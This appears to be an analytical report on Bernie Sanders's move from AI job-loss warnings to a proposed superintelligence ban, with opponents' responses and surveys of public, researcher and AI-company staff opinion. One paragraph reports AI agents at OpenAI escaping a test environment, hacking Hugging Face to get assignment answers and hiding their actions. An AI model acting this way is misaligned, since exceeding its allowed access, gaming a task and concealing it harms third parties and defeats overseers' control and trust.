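In a December 2025 interview with CNN, Sanders still talked mostly about work. Bowden reports in *Bernie Sanders calls for pause in AI development* that he asked about the technology billionaires, "What are they gonna do when people have no jobs?" Over the following year, he stopped putting work first.

| Date | Document | Jobs | Survival | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
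| October 2025 | Staff report | The main subject | Not in the executive summary | Shorter week, robot tax, stock for workers |
| February 2026 | Senate speech | First | Second, as a fear of "some very knowledgeable people" | Moratorium on new data centers |
| March 2026 | Data center bill | Most of the warnings it quotes | Includes one estimate of the risk of extinction | Moratorium until new laws pass |
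| June 2026 | Senate speech | First in the list of dangers | Last in the list | Public ownership of half of the big AI companies |
| September 3, 2026 | Announcement of the superintelligence bill | Absent | First | Ban and pause |
| December 2, 2026 | "National emergency" speech | One of several threats | The greatest threat | Ban and pause |

In February, according to the Congressional Record (2026), Sanders began with "massive job displacement" and went on to democracy, children and war before mentioning that AI might become independent of human control. He admitted that this "may sound like science fiction" but said he was deeply concerned about it. He told the Senate that the United States should not race China toward either mass unemployment or an AI that "destroys the planet".

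The following month he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. It would stop the construction of large data centers, the buildings full of computers on which AI runs. The bill opens with ten warnings about AI, mostly from rich men who run companies. Six contain forecasts about automation or lost jobs. In the ninth, Geoffrey Hinton, the Turing Award winner who signed the extinction statement, estimates that AI has a 10 to 20% chance of wiping out humanity. The bill also quotes the call to prohibit superintelligence. The moratorium would last until Congress passed laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, protect workers from displacement, share the industry's wealth, and keep data centers from raising electricity bills or harming the environment.

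A data center moratorium suits a campaign that combines several fears. Someone who worries about extinction can support it because it slows AI down, a warehouse worker because it delays automation, and a retired couple because they don't want a noisy building behind their house.

In a speech in June 2026, Sanders proposed that the public should own half the stock of the largest AI companies. He estimated that the resulting fund would be worth $7 trillion and wanted it to pay the American people an annual dividend of 5% (Congressional Record, June 22, 2026). He listed jobs first among AI's dangers and loss of control last, after privacy, elections and war. The plan is hard to reconcile with the ban on the companies' most ambitious products that he proposed less than three months later, because the fund would depend on AI profits and the ban would presumably reduce its value.

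Events during the summer, unrelated to employment, gave Sanders a reason to change. More than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) got out of a closed test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for an assignment. They hid what they were doing, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). OpenAI took almost two weeks to notice. In August Sanders wrote to ask AI companies to pause. His letter, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders published, quotes promises by Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI to stop or delay development if their systems became too dangerous.

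### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 3 and introduced it on September 23. The first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sanders's office, is about machines that humans can't control. It mentions hacking, new viruses and bioweapons, but not jobs. By the introduction, Sanders was calling AI "an existential threat to humanity" in a press release reprinted in the Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

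The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence sets safety rules. People who break the ban could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government would also seek international agreements to stop superintelligence elsewhere.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a one-page summary by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two parts. The first covers any system that can plan and carry out the "disempowerment of humanity". The second covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The wording in the September 23 press release is narrower, with "exceeds" in place of "match or exceed" and "most domains" in place of a broad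 range of tasks.

The second part would protect jobs, even though the sponsors did not present it that way. An AI that matches people at a broad range of mental work could replace an accountant or a programmer. In February Sanders had quoted OpenAI's charter, whose stated mission is to build systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and had asked what would happen to the workers. Under the bill, OpenAI could not build such systems. But the bill would do nothing for a cashier replaced by a self-checkout machine or a call-center agent replaced by an ordinary chatbot.

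On December 2 Sanders told the Senate that AI was a "national emergency". Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) presents human survival as his main point and the loss of millions of jobs as a danger "short of total societal destruction". Hindustan Times' *Bernie Sanders calls AI a 'national emergency'* reports that he listed jobs, privacy, children and democracy first, then called the future of the human race an even bigger worry. In both accounts, he worries more about survival than about jobs. He relied on experts such as Hinton and said he was no expert himself. He conceded that his critics might be right and AI might turn out well without new laws, but said he would "rather be safe than sorry". He plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets in January 2027.

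"Rather safe than sorry" is a better argument about extinction than about jobs. Laid-off workers can find other work or receive support, and Congress can correct a mistake in labor policy a few years later, but extinction is permanent. That may be one reason the remedies became harsher as the subject changed from jobs to extinction. The argument still holds only if the danger is reasonably likely and the ban would reduce it, and most of Sanders's opponents dispute one of these points.

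### How opponents answer

Opponents answered the warnings about jobs by citing earlier technologies. The Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders can’t and won’t stop AI development, and that’s good*, an editorial response to the data center moratorium, argues that cars left few blacksmiths in work, but that new technology creates more and better-paid jobs over time. This is a fair objection to the 97 million figure, which leaves out new jobs. It is weaker against Sanders's claim that AI will be a general substitute for labor, because new jobs help workers only if AI can't do those too. The Examiner also doubts that China would slow its AI development.

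Responses to the September bill hardly mention jobs. Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, said in a statement (ITIF, 2026) that a ban would be "a profound mistake" because better AI could speed up medical research and lower costs for families. President Trump rejected the idea because he wants America to lead the AI race.

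Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who has long criticized AI companies, accepts much more of the case. In 2023 he urged the Senate to create an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause of several years may be necessary. But Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, does not support the bill, because he opposes a permanent ban that only one country adopts.

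*Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, objects to the bill's drafting. It explains that the bill also bans any system that shows one of six "precursor" traits, which "could lead to" superintelligence. The first is the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. But the sponsors said in their press release that today's models can automate research to build smarter AI, so by their own account the bill would outlaw products that companies already have. Supporters may reply that this is the purpose of a pause, but "could lead to" is vague, and a researcher who faces prison needs to know what is illegal.

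In November Casar called for a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. The 2025 staff report had discussed the same process as a matter of lost programming jobs, describing engineers who create replacements who create their own replacements. A year later it was the danger Casar most wanted Congress to deal with.

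Others accuse Sanders of giving AI companies free advertising by repeating such warnings. Townhall's *Bernie Sanders’ War on Big Tech Just Became Their Perfect Ad Campaign* (2026) argues that Sanders distrusts billionaires but has let them write his policy. The conservative site also describes AI systems as very complex "if-then" trees and says that truly autonomous ones are decades away. That description is wrong, since programmers do not write a modern model's behavior as a list of rules, and the summer's runaway agents had already acted on their own for days. The criticism of Sanders's sources is stronger, because he quotes the company heads whenever they sound alarmed and asks the public not to trust them otherwise. He could reply that an admission that hurts the speaker is more believable than a boast, though it's disputed whether these admissions hurt the company heads.

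Some people inside the AI companies supported Sanders. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026), Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". The bill had little chance of passing in the Republican Congress of 2026.

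### Bannon and the right

Steve Bannon, who was President Trump's chief strategist in 2017 and now hosts the *War Room* show, holds a similar combination of views. In May 2025 he warned that AI would destroy the entry-level jobs that people need in their twenties. That summer he campaigned against a Republican plan to keep states from regulating AI for ten years, and the Senate removed the plan from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1. In October he signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Axios notes that he and Sanders also both oppose data centers.

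Sanders and Bannon both blame a small group of very rich men in technology. This may make it easier for them to combine fear for jobs with fear for humanity, because these men's companies threaten workers' wages and, in Sanders and Bannon's view, everyone's future. Someone who blames nobody in particular has less reason to connect a lost call-center job with human extinction.

People who agree about the danger still disagree about what to do. Blaze Media, the outlet that Glenn Beck founded, is close to this part of the right, and Beck signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Blaze Media's *Bern notice* argues that the dangers should be taken seriously but that a federal department is the wrong answer. It cites the Postal Service's $9 billion loss in 2025, while admitting that the Postal Service proves little about regulating AI, and warns that politicians would abuse the power to decide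 which AI systems may exist.

### Do voters want to protect particular professions?

Both campaigns need public support, but most voters seem reluctant to protect particular jobs from automation. The Argument, an American magazine, polled 3,008 registered voters from May 29 to June 3, 2026, and asked them about banning automation industry by industry. Jain reports that voters opposed a ban in most industries, with the exceptions of software engineering and manufacturing.

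Jain's explanation is that these two industries are already the most exposed to AI, and that voters react once a danger becomes real. He compares this to the Supreme Court's 2022 decision to end the constitutional right to abortion, which hurt Republicans far more than earlier polls had suggested. The explanation is plausible for software but less convincing for manufacturing, because factories lost jobs to older machines and foreign competition long before ChatGPT, and politicians in both parties have promised for decades to bring those jobs back. Voters may simply sympathize with factory workers.

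The result is weaker evidence about Hollywood than it seems, because a ban on automation is a much stronger measure than the consent, disclosure and pay that the writers and actors won. A voter could easily oppose a law against AI in films and still think that a studio should pay an actor for using his face. People also tend to avoid bans when a poll offers something milder. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* found that likely voters preferred required safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems. But when the only choices were a temporary ban and no rules, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no rules.

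Voters are more supportive of help that goes to everyone. In The Argument's poll, they supported a jobs guarantee or a universal basic income, a regular payment to every person, if AI caused the widespread problems people fear. Jerusalem Demsas, the magazine's editor, warned that these voters might have very different policies in mind, such as an income of $15,000 or one of $50,000. A poll for Working Families Power, a progressive group with a stake in the issue, also found support for government action against mass unemployment. According to Common Dreams' *Fearing Mass Job Loss, Working-Class US Voters Believe Government Must Act*, 73% of some 2,500 working-class voters worried that AI would cause job losses in the country.

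These results favor Drescher's way of speaking over a plea for actors alone. They also suggest that Sanders did not have to stop talking about jobs to find support, though his later subject has supporters too. Blaze Media's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) describes a Politico poll from mid-September 2026 in which 48% of adults wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. A ban on superintelligence may also be easier to accept than a ban on automation in an industry such as banking, because it would take away nothing people already use.

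Sanders's most popular proposal is probably a national moratorium on new AI data centers, which people can support without fearing for humanity or for jobs. In June he cited a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, in which 63% of respondents, including 58% of Republicans, supported a moratorium of at least a year. In December he said that voters in 46 of 47 communities had chosen to halt or limit data center construction. Many of them may have done so because of their electricity bills.

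## What the public fears and what AI researchers fear

Sanders relies on experts such as Geoffrey Hinton. But Hinton and everyone who signed the statements on extinction and superintelligence chose to speak out, so their warnings don't show what most AI researchers think. In polls that put similar questions to researchers and the public, researchers are on average far more optimistic about AI, especially about its effect on work, but about as worried as the public about false information and bias. Unlike other experts, Anthropic's staff expect much higher unemployment than the public does.

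### Pew's comparison of experts and the public

Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) combines two surveys from 2024. In August, 5,410 adults from Pew's regular panel took the first survey. Between August and October, 1,013 AI experts answered many of the same questions online.

Nobody keeps a list of AI experts, so Pew made one from the names of people who had presented or published at 21 conferences in 2023 and 2024, leaving out those who lived outside the United States. The conferences ranged from NeurIPS, one of the field's main research meetings, to trade events such as the AI in Finance Summit New York. A doctoral student with one paper therefore counts as an expert, and a bank manager who gave a talk on fraud detection might too. Pew found email addresses for 7,933 of the 8,377 people on the list. Few people replied to the first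 invitations, so Pew waited for the autumn term and, after a test, offered a $25 gift card. In the end, 12% took part.

Because the response rate was so low, the people who answered may differ from those who didn't. Pollsters usually correct for this by weighting, but nobody knows the true make-up of the field, so Pew left the answers unweighted and warns that they represent only the experts who responded. Of these, 74% were men, 40% were students, 66% worked at a college or university and only 21% worked at a private company.

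| | U.S. adults | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs in the U.S. over 20 years | 64% | 39% |
| Expect AI to lead to more jobs | 5% | 19% |
| Extremely or very concerned about AI eliminating jobs | 56% | 25% |
| Expect AI's impact on the U.S. over 20 years to be positive | 17% | 56% |
| Expect it to be negative | 35% | 15% |
| Think AI is more likely to harm than benefit them personally | 43% | 15% |
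| Extremely or very concerned about inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Extremely or very concerned about bias in AI decisions | 55% | 55% |

The experts were calm about jobs even though they rated AI's abilities more highly than the public did. They were more likely to say that today's AI would do better than people at many kinds of work, such as driving (51% against 19%). And 74% of them thought it extremely or very likely that AI would make people more productive over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. Experts can expect machines to take over many tasks without expecting mass unemployment if they think new jobs will appear. A third of the experts thought AI would make little difference to the number of jobs, compared with 14% of the public.

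Some experts expect job losses without being highly concerned about them. In the survey, 39% expected fewer jobs but only 25% were highly concerned about job loss, so at least 14% fell into this group. Pew also interviewed 30 of the experts. One was excited about automating code even though much of their own job was software engineering. Another was much gloomier, expecting truck drivers to be gone in 10 or 20 years and guessing that AI was creating about 10 jobs for every 1,000 it took away.

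When Pew asked about particular occupations, the experts were more pessimistic than the public about some of them. They were nearly twice as likely to expect fewer jobs for truck drivers (62% against 33%), and also more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers (38% against 23%). The public was more pessimistic about teachers (43% against 31%). The two groups gave the same figure for cashiers (73%) and almost the same for journalists (about 60%). An expert who has followed progress in self-driving cars will naturally worry more about truckers than somebody who has never seen one. But the experts' optimism about the total number of jobs is harder to explain, because they expect several of these professions to lose jobs. They must be counting on new work elsewhere, or on losses too small to change the overall number.

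Most experts still expected AI to harm elections (61%, compared with 50% of the public), and 56% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. These concerns are about immediate harms that don't depend on anyone losing a job.

The experts probably know better than the public and also have more to gain. Among them, 76% expected AI to benefit them personally, compared with 24% of the public. But those who worked for companies were only somewhat more likely than those at universities to expect a positive impact on the country (63% against 55%), so an AI company's salary doesn't explain much of their optimism. Gender made a larger difference, as 63% of the male experts and 36% of the female ones expected a positive impact. If half the experts had been women, the overall figure would have been about 50% instead of 56%, which is still almost three times the public's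 17%.

One result in the table seems to contradict the usual pattern, in which people fear more for others than for themselves. More adults expected AI to harm them (43%) than expected it to have a negative impact on the country (35%). The likely cause is that the two questions offered different answers. For the country, respondents could answer that the impact would be equally positive and negative, and 33% did. For themselves, they could choose only harm, benefit or not sure. When Pew offered the same answers for both questions in a February 2026 survey of 5,119 adults, the usual pattern appeared. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40% expected a negative impact on society over the next 20 years and 31% expected a negative impact on themselves.

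### What the public has feared since

Pew repeated the jobs question in June 2026. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that 71% of 3,488 adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Another 5% expected more jobs, 10% expected little difference and 14% were not sure. The margin of error was 1.8 points in 2026 and 1.6 points in 2024, so chance is unlikely to explain the seven-point rise.

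General concern about AI did not rise along with expectations of job losses. The share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI jumped from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, and it was 52% again in 2026, although it had kept climbing among adults under 30. People can evidently come to expect job losses without becoming more concerned about AI as a whole. Perhaps they were already concerned, or perhaps they find AI useful enough to make up for the expected losses.

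The 71% is not directly comparable with the experts' 39%, because the experts answered almost two years earlier, when AI could do much less. Their views may also have changed.

In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 American adults to rate the risks of AI for society, and 57% rated them high or very high (Kennedy, Yam et al., 2025, *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*). Pew then asked these people to explain the main reason in their own words. The most common kind of answer, given by 27%, was that AI would erode human abilities and connections, for instance by making people lazy or less able to think for themselves. One schoolteacher feared for children's curiosity, which she thought needed the struggle of real learning. Another 18% were worried about telling true information from false, 17% about whether people could control AI, and 11% about criminal or other malicious uses.

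Only people who saw high risks got this question, so the 27% amounts to about 15% of all adults, and the 17% to about 10%. People in the second group also do not necessarily fear for humanity. Pew's example is a man in his sixties who thought society would be too slow to regulate AI, which a person could believe without expecting machines to take over.

When Americans describe their fears about AI in their own words, lost abilities come first, perhaps because many have seen a child or a colleague stop doing their own writing. Few people would guess this from the ratings. In the 2024 survey, 56% were highly concerned about job loss and 57% about less connection between people, so the two seemed equally frightening. Ratings show whether people have a fear when somebody brings it up, but not which fear comes to mind first.

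Job loss came first again when people chose from a list. Anthropic (2026) published a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans, which YouGov conducted online in November and December 2025. AI-induced job loss was the most common fear in every state and was shared by 64% of Americans. Dependence on AI for thinking came second, at 56%. According to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent*, misinformation followed at 52%, and a rogue AI that destroys civilization came last at 27%. Only 15% of respondents trusted AI companies to make the right decisions about the technology.

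Dependence on AI ranked second, which fits what people told Pew, but Anthropic also asked whether the fear matched their experience. About one in five of those who worried about losing the ability to think for themselves said they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow, compared with about a third of those who did not worry about it. People who rely heavily on AI may not mind doing so, and those who worry may be thinking of other people.

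### What researchers name as their top worry

The Centre for Responsible Innovation at University College London (UCL) ran a much larger survey than Pew's, which also let researchers answer in their own words. It asked more than 4,000 AI researchers from universities, companies and government in over 90 countries a single question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam describes the results in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, published on the website of the research program Responsible AI UK. She wrote in the month after the publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence, and presents the survey as a correction to warnings of that kind.

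Karanam sorted the answers by hand after trying automatic methods. She thinks hand coding captured more of the range of issues but admits that it involves subjective judgment. In her table of 3,718 answers and 50 categories, the threat to human existence ranks sixteenth, with 3.4% of answers.

| What researchers said worried them most | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
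| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Researchers named exaggerated claims about AI more often than extinction. They rarely mentioned the loss of skills, which led the public's list. Even with overuse, uncritical use and lost creativity added, the total is at most 9.6%, compared with 27% in Pew's survey, although Pew's figure covers only people who rated the risks as high. Researchers mostly worry about what other people will do with AI. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use, but few of those answers described a specific case.

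The headline figure of 3% probably understates how many researchers worry about the threat to humanity, which includes a permanent loss of control. Karanam's categories divide that threat into existential risk, disempowerment, and alignment and control, which means making AI act on human values and keeping it under human authority. The percentages in the full table add up to about 137%, so one answer could fall into several categories. The three categories together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers, depending on how much they overlap. At the upper end, researchers named these dangers about as often as they named jobs. But not everyone who mentioned control had a catastrophe in mind. One of Karanam's examples, making high-stakes decisions with an AI whose values nobody has checked, could apply to a hospital.

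### Why "not my top worry" differs from "not worried"

A person's top worry is seldom their only one, so the survey doesn't support the subtitle of Karanam's article, which answers the question in the title with "Our survey suggests not". Only 0.9% of the AI researchers named fraud as their top worry, but that doesn't mean the other 99% don't care about it.

A danger can also rank low because it seems unlikely, even if it would be worse than all the others. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, and the median answer was 5%. A researcher who gives that answer may still rank fake videos higher because they are certain. But a 5% risk is serious, and most people would not board a plane with that chance of crashing.

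Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 AI experts comes closer to measuring whether researchers are worried at all. In the survey, 78% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. People can agree with this statement without being worried themselves, and some people agree with almost any statement, so the 78% is probably too high as a measure of worry, much as Karanam's 3% is too low.

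Pew's 2024 survey falls between them. In it, 20% of experts thought AI was extremely or very likely to cause major harm to humans over the next 20 years, compared with 35% of the public. Another 46% of experts considered it unlikely, and the remaining third or so chose "somewhat likely", were unsure or did not answer. "Major harm" could mean a series of fatal accidents as well as extinction. Still, the share of experts who expected it was about six times the share of UCL respondents who named existential risk.

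*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 118 AI experts and 396 registered U.S. voters. To recruit the experts, the researchers emailed 8,000 people who had published at one of the three top machine learning conferences and offered them $50 for ten minutes of their time. Respondents used sliders to rate 18 risks, including economic disruption, loss of privacy, terrorist attacks, collapse of civilization and extinction. They separately rated each risk's likelihood within "a decade or two", from 0 to 100%, and its impact on society, from negligible to catastrophic.

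Both experts and voters judged the existential risks (an AI-run dystopia, civilizational collapse and extinction) much less likely than the other risks but much more severe. That combination puts a danger low on a list of top worries. Voters gave the risks higher ratings than experts did for both likelihood and impact, and they also considered the existential risks more likely. Voters were keener to slow AI down, while more experts wanted to maintain or speed up the pace. Gruetzemacher and colleagues could not tell whether the voters were alarmist or the experts complacent, and they point out that experts may have reasons to play down dangers they are helping to create.

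The study is now mainly of historical interest. Its respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT came out, and only about one in 67 of the experts who received the email completed the survey. Those who did may have been unusually worried or unusually unworried. The sample of voters was also small for one meant to represent the whole electorate. Asking separately how bad a harm would be and how likely it is remains useful, because it shows what people disagree about. A voter and a researcher might disagree about how bad a bioweapon attack would be or about whether anybody will carry one out, and each disagreement needs a different conversation.

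A later comparison applied the same idea to good outcomes as well as bad ones. In *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025) asked 1,110 members of the public and 119 academic AI experts about 71 short scenarios, from "AI creates many jobs" to "AI considers humans as a threat". Each person rated a random 15 of them for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The experts thought the scenarios more likely than the public did, but saw lower risks and greater benefits.

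Experts gave higher probabilities than the public here, whereas in 2023 voters had given the higher ones. The two results are compatible because Gruetzemacher and colleagues asked only about dangers, while Brauner and colleagues asked about AI's future in general. An expert who expects AI to change a great deal, mostly for the better, would give high probabilities when asked about its future in general, but lower ones than a voter when asked only about dangers. Brauner and colleagues also found that experts gave risk less weight relative to benefit than the public did when judging a scenario as a whole. An expert and a member of the public could therefore agree on how risky a use of AI was and still disagree on whether it was worth having. The two groups made similar judgments about AI in medical diagnosis and about criminal uses, but differed on AI that decides legal cases or makes political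 decisions.

### What Anthropic's staff expect

The experts in Pew's survey were mostly academics, and people who build the most advanced systems could have different views. In October 2026, Anthropic published *The AI expectations gap*, which compares its staff's views with the public's. According to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*, 1,334 employees answered an internal poll between August 9 and 12, and the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 U.S. adults between August 11 and 23.

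About a quarter of Anthropic's staff and a similar share of the public thought AI could already design, conduct and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*, an Italian news report. But nine in ten employees expected AI to be able to do this by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Similarly, 91% of the staff and 39% of the public expected AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2030, though the public's share had risen to 44% when Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults in September. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public thought AI would never manage it, compared with at most 2% of the staff.

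TecnoAndroid argues that if the staff were just impressed by models that outsiders can't use, they would also have rated today's AI more highly, and concludes that the groups disagree about how fast AI will improve. Using AI at work makes some difference. Among Americans who regularly do so, 56% expected AI to be capable by 2030 of at least seven of eight tasks, ranging from routine email to the Nobel-level discovery, compared with 28% of those who had never tried it. But 96% of Anthropic's staff expected this, so experience with ordinary AI products closes less than half of the gap between people who have never tried AI and the staff.

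Unlike Pew's experts, Anthropic's staff are more pessimistic about jobs than the public. *Anthropic 内部调查*, an account of the study by the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that most of the staff expected U.S. unemployment to exceed 12% in 2030, while most American workers expected it to be around 8% or lower. The rate at the time was 4.2%. On average, the staff expected AI to be able to do 75% of their own work by 2030, while American workers expected 28%.

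Several things could explain why Pew's experts were calmer than the public about jobs while Anthropic's staff expected something close to a depression. Pew's experts answered in 2024 and Anthropic's staff in 2026, after two years of rapid progress. Pew asked about the number of jobs over 20 years, which leaves time for new ones to appear, while Anthropic asked about unemployment in 2030, which leaves very little. Anthropic's staff also gave a forecast and did not say how much it frightened them. Their median forecast for economic growth in 2030 was 17.1%, compared with the public's 5.4%. Actual growth in 2025 was 2.2%. Someone who expects the country to become that rich might think it can easily afford to support people without work.

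The staff's forecast should carry some weight, because they use the newest systems every day. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, argues that the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so what happens there may soon happen elsewhere. But many employers have less flexible procedures and fewer tasks that software can do, so a software company's experience is a poor guide to what will happen in a nursing home or on a building site.

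The 1,334 colleagues are also not independent of one another. They chose to work at Anthropic, they talk to each other, and their chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already made a similar forecast. TecnoAndroid adds that AI companies' value depends heavily on what people expect AI will be able to do, so the staff have a stake in being believed.

Among both Anthropic's staff and American workers, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. But although Anthropic's staff thought AI would be able to do three-quarters of their work, 95% expected the company's workforce to grow within a year. Anthropic reported separately that junior staff made up a sharply smaller share of its technical hires as AI agents took on more of the work.

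## Workers who expect job losses but not their own

Many people outside the AI industry think that AI will take other people's jobs but not their own. Anthropic's staff have a similar view, mostly expecting high unemployment nationwide but more hiring at their own company. In surveys that cover both subjects, usually about half as many people fear for their own job as for jobs in general. This doesn't by itself prove anybody wrong, because most people would keep their jobs even if unemployment reached 20%.

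### British workers and their employers

King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026) reports an April 2026 survey by the polling company Opinium. The survey had a main sample of 2,000 people aged 16 or over in the UK, 1,215 of whom had jobs, and separate samples of 1,002 people aged 16 to 29, 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers at businesses with more than ten employees.

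Asked to choose between two statements about the future of work, 57% of the public chose the statement that AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates and lead to widespread unemployment. Only 17% thought AI would create at least as many jobs as it eliminates, and the rest didn't know. Workers (54%), young people (56%) and students (55%) were about as likely as the public to expect widespread unemployment. Employers were more hopeful, with 37% expecting widespread unemployment and 49% expecting at least as many new jobs as lost ones.

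The pollsters also asked how worried people were about several effects of AI. Among workers, 69% were worried about the economic impact of job losses, but only 38% were worried that AI would replace their own job, and 55% were not. Because the same workers answered both questions on the same scale, this 31-point gap is better evidence than a comparison of two separate polls. The questions still don't match perfectly. A hairdresser who is sure no machine will replace her may worry about the economic impact of job losses because her customers could run out of money, which is partly a worry about herself.

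At least 24% of workers must have both feared for the economy and felt safe themselves, since 69% and 55% add up to 124%. The share could be as high as 55%.

Just over half of workers (52%) also thought it unlikely that AI would ever force them to retrain for another career, while 29% thought it likely. Nearly half said that AI could do very little or none of their daily work to their own standard. Yet 56% of the public thought AI was likely to eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years, as Dario Amodei had predicted.

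Employers also worried less about their own organizations than about the wider economy. While 63% were worried about the economic impact of job losses, 45% were worried about AI replacing jobs in their own organization. Some 26% of employers thought AI would replace at least a quarter of their organization's entry-level roles within three years, compared with 44% of the public who thought this would happen to entry-level roles as a whole. Employers may know more about hiring than the public does, or they may, like workers, tend to expect job losses elsewhere.

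Of the 460 employers who used AI, 22% had already made people redundant or reduced hiring because of it. Half of all employers surveyed said that if AI meant they needed fewer staff, they would see cutting jobs as a straightforward business decision or a positive step. Only 17% said they would find the decision very difficult and try to avoid it.

### Your own thinking and other people's

The same survey shows that the personal–collective gap extends beyond jobs. King's College London asked a random half of the main sample (996 people) whether AI tools were making "your own ability to think for yourself" better or worse, and asked the other half (1,004 people) the same question about "people's ability to think for themselves".

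| Answer | Your own ability | People's ability |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 4% | 3% |
| Somewhat better | 11% | 8% |
| No difference | 30% | 16% |
| Somewhat worse | 17% | 32% |
| Much worse | 10% | 28% |
| Don't know | 10% | 13% |
| I don't use AI tools | 18% | Not offered |

Altogether, 27% of those asked about their own thinking thought AI was making it worse, compared with 60% of those asked about people's thinking. Each respondent saw only one version of the question, so they could not have been trying to look consistent, or to look better than others. With about 1,000 people in each half, chance alone could explain a difference of about four points, but not 33.

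A flaw in the design accounts for part of the difference. Only people asked about themselves could say they don't use AI tools, and 18% did. Excluding them raises the share who thought their own thinking was getting worse from 27% to 33%. Even if all the non-users had answered "worse", the total would be 45%, still well below 60%.

The gap was much smaller among students, nearly all of whom use AI. Among female students, 46% thought AI was harming their own thinking and 59% thought it was harming people's thinking. Among male students, the figures were 28% and 36%. Male students were the only group in which more people thought AI was improving their own thinking (41%) than harming it. Many people in the wider public may be judging a technology that they mostly see others use.

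### The same people rate themselves and society

A survey can show how a person compares himself with others only if it asks the same people both questions, which a split sample does not do. *Study Report*, by Travis M., describes a study that did. The website Clearer Thinking, which publishes research and free tools on reasoning, recruited 403 Americans in October 2025 through its own platform. Before reading about particular dangers, the participants rated their concern about AI's effects on their own lives and on society.

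About a third (35%) were highly concerned about their own lives, and 55% about society. When Travis M. compared each person's two answers, 43% were more concerned about society than about themselves, and 2.4% (about ten people) were more concerned about themselves. The other 54% gave both the same rating. On average, the rating for society was half a point higher on a scale from 0 to 5.

More than half of the participants (54%) showed no gap, and the average gap came from a large minority, nearly all of whom were more worried for society than for themselves. The scale had few steps, though, so some of the 54% may also have been slightly more worried for society. The questions were about AI in general, and the answers might be different for jobs alone.

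Next, the participants rated 16 specific concerns, presented in random order, from "not at all concerned" (0) to "extremely concerned" (4). Misinformation, including fake videos, ranked first, followed by scams and the use of AI for authoritarian control. Job loss ranked fourth, followed by concentration of power, autonomous weapons, handing over increasing control to AI, ideological bias, plagiarism, discrimination, inequality, and people passing off AI's work as their own. Superintelligence ranked thirteenth, above only low-quality AI content, relationships with AI, and the possible suffering of AI systems.

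The ranking is approximate. The top three concerns were clearly ahead of the bottom twelve, but job loss might belong with the top three because their margins of error overlapped. Many of the differences further down are too small to mean much. AI suffering was clearly last, and was the only concern with an average below 2, or "somewhat concerned".

Superintelligence's thirteenth place also understates how much these people feared for humanity. The definition described an AI that far surpasses people in every domain and gains the power to shape civilization. But humans could also lose control permanently through a gradual process, and participants who feared that could give a high rating to handing over control, which ranked seventh.

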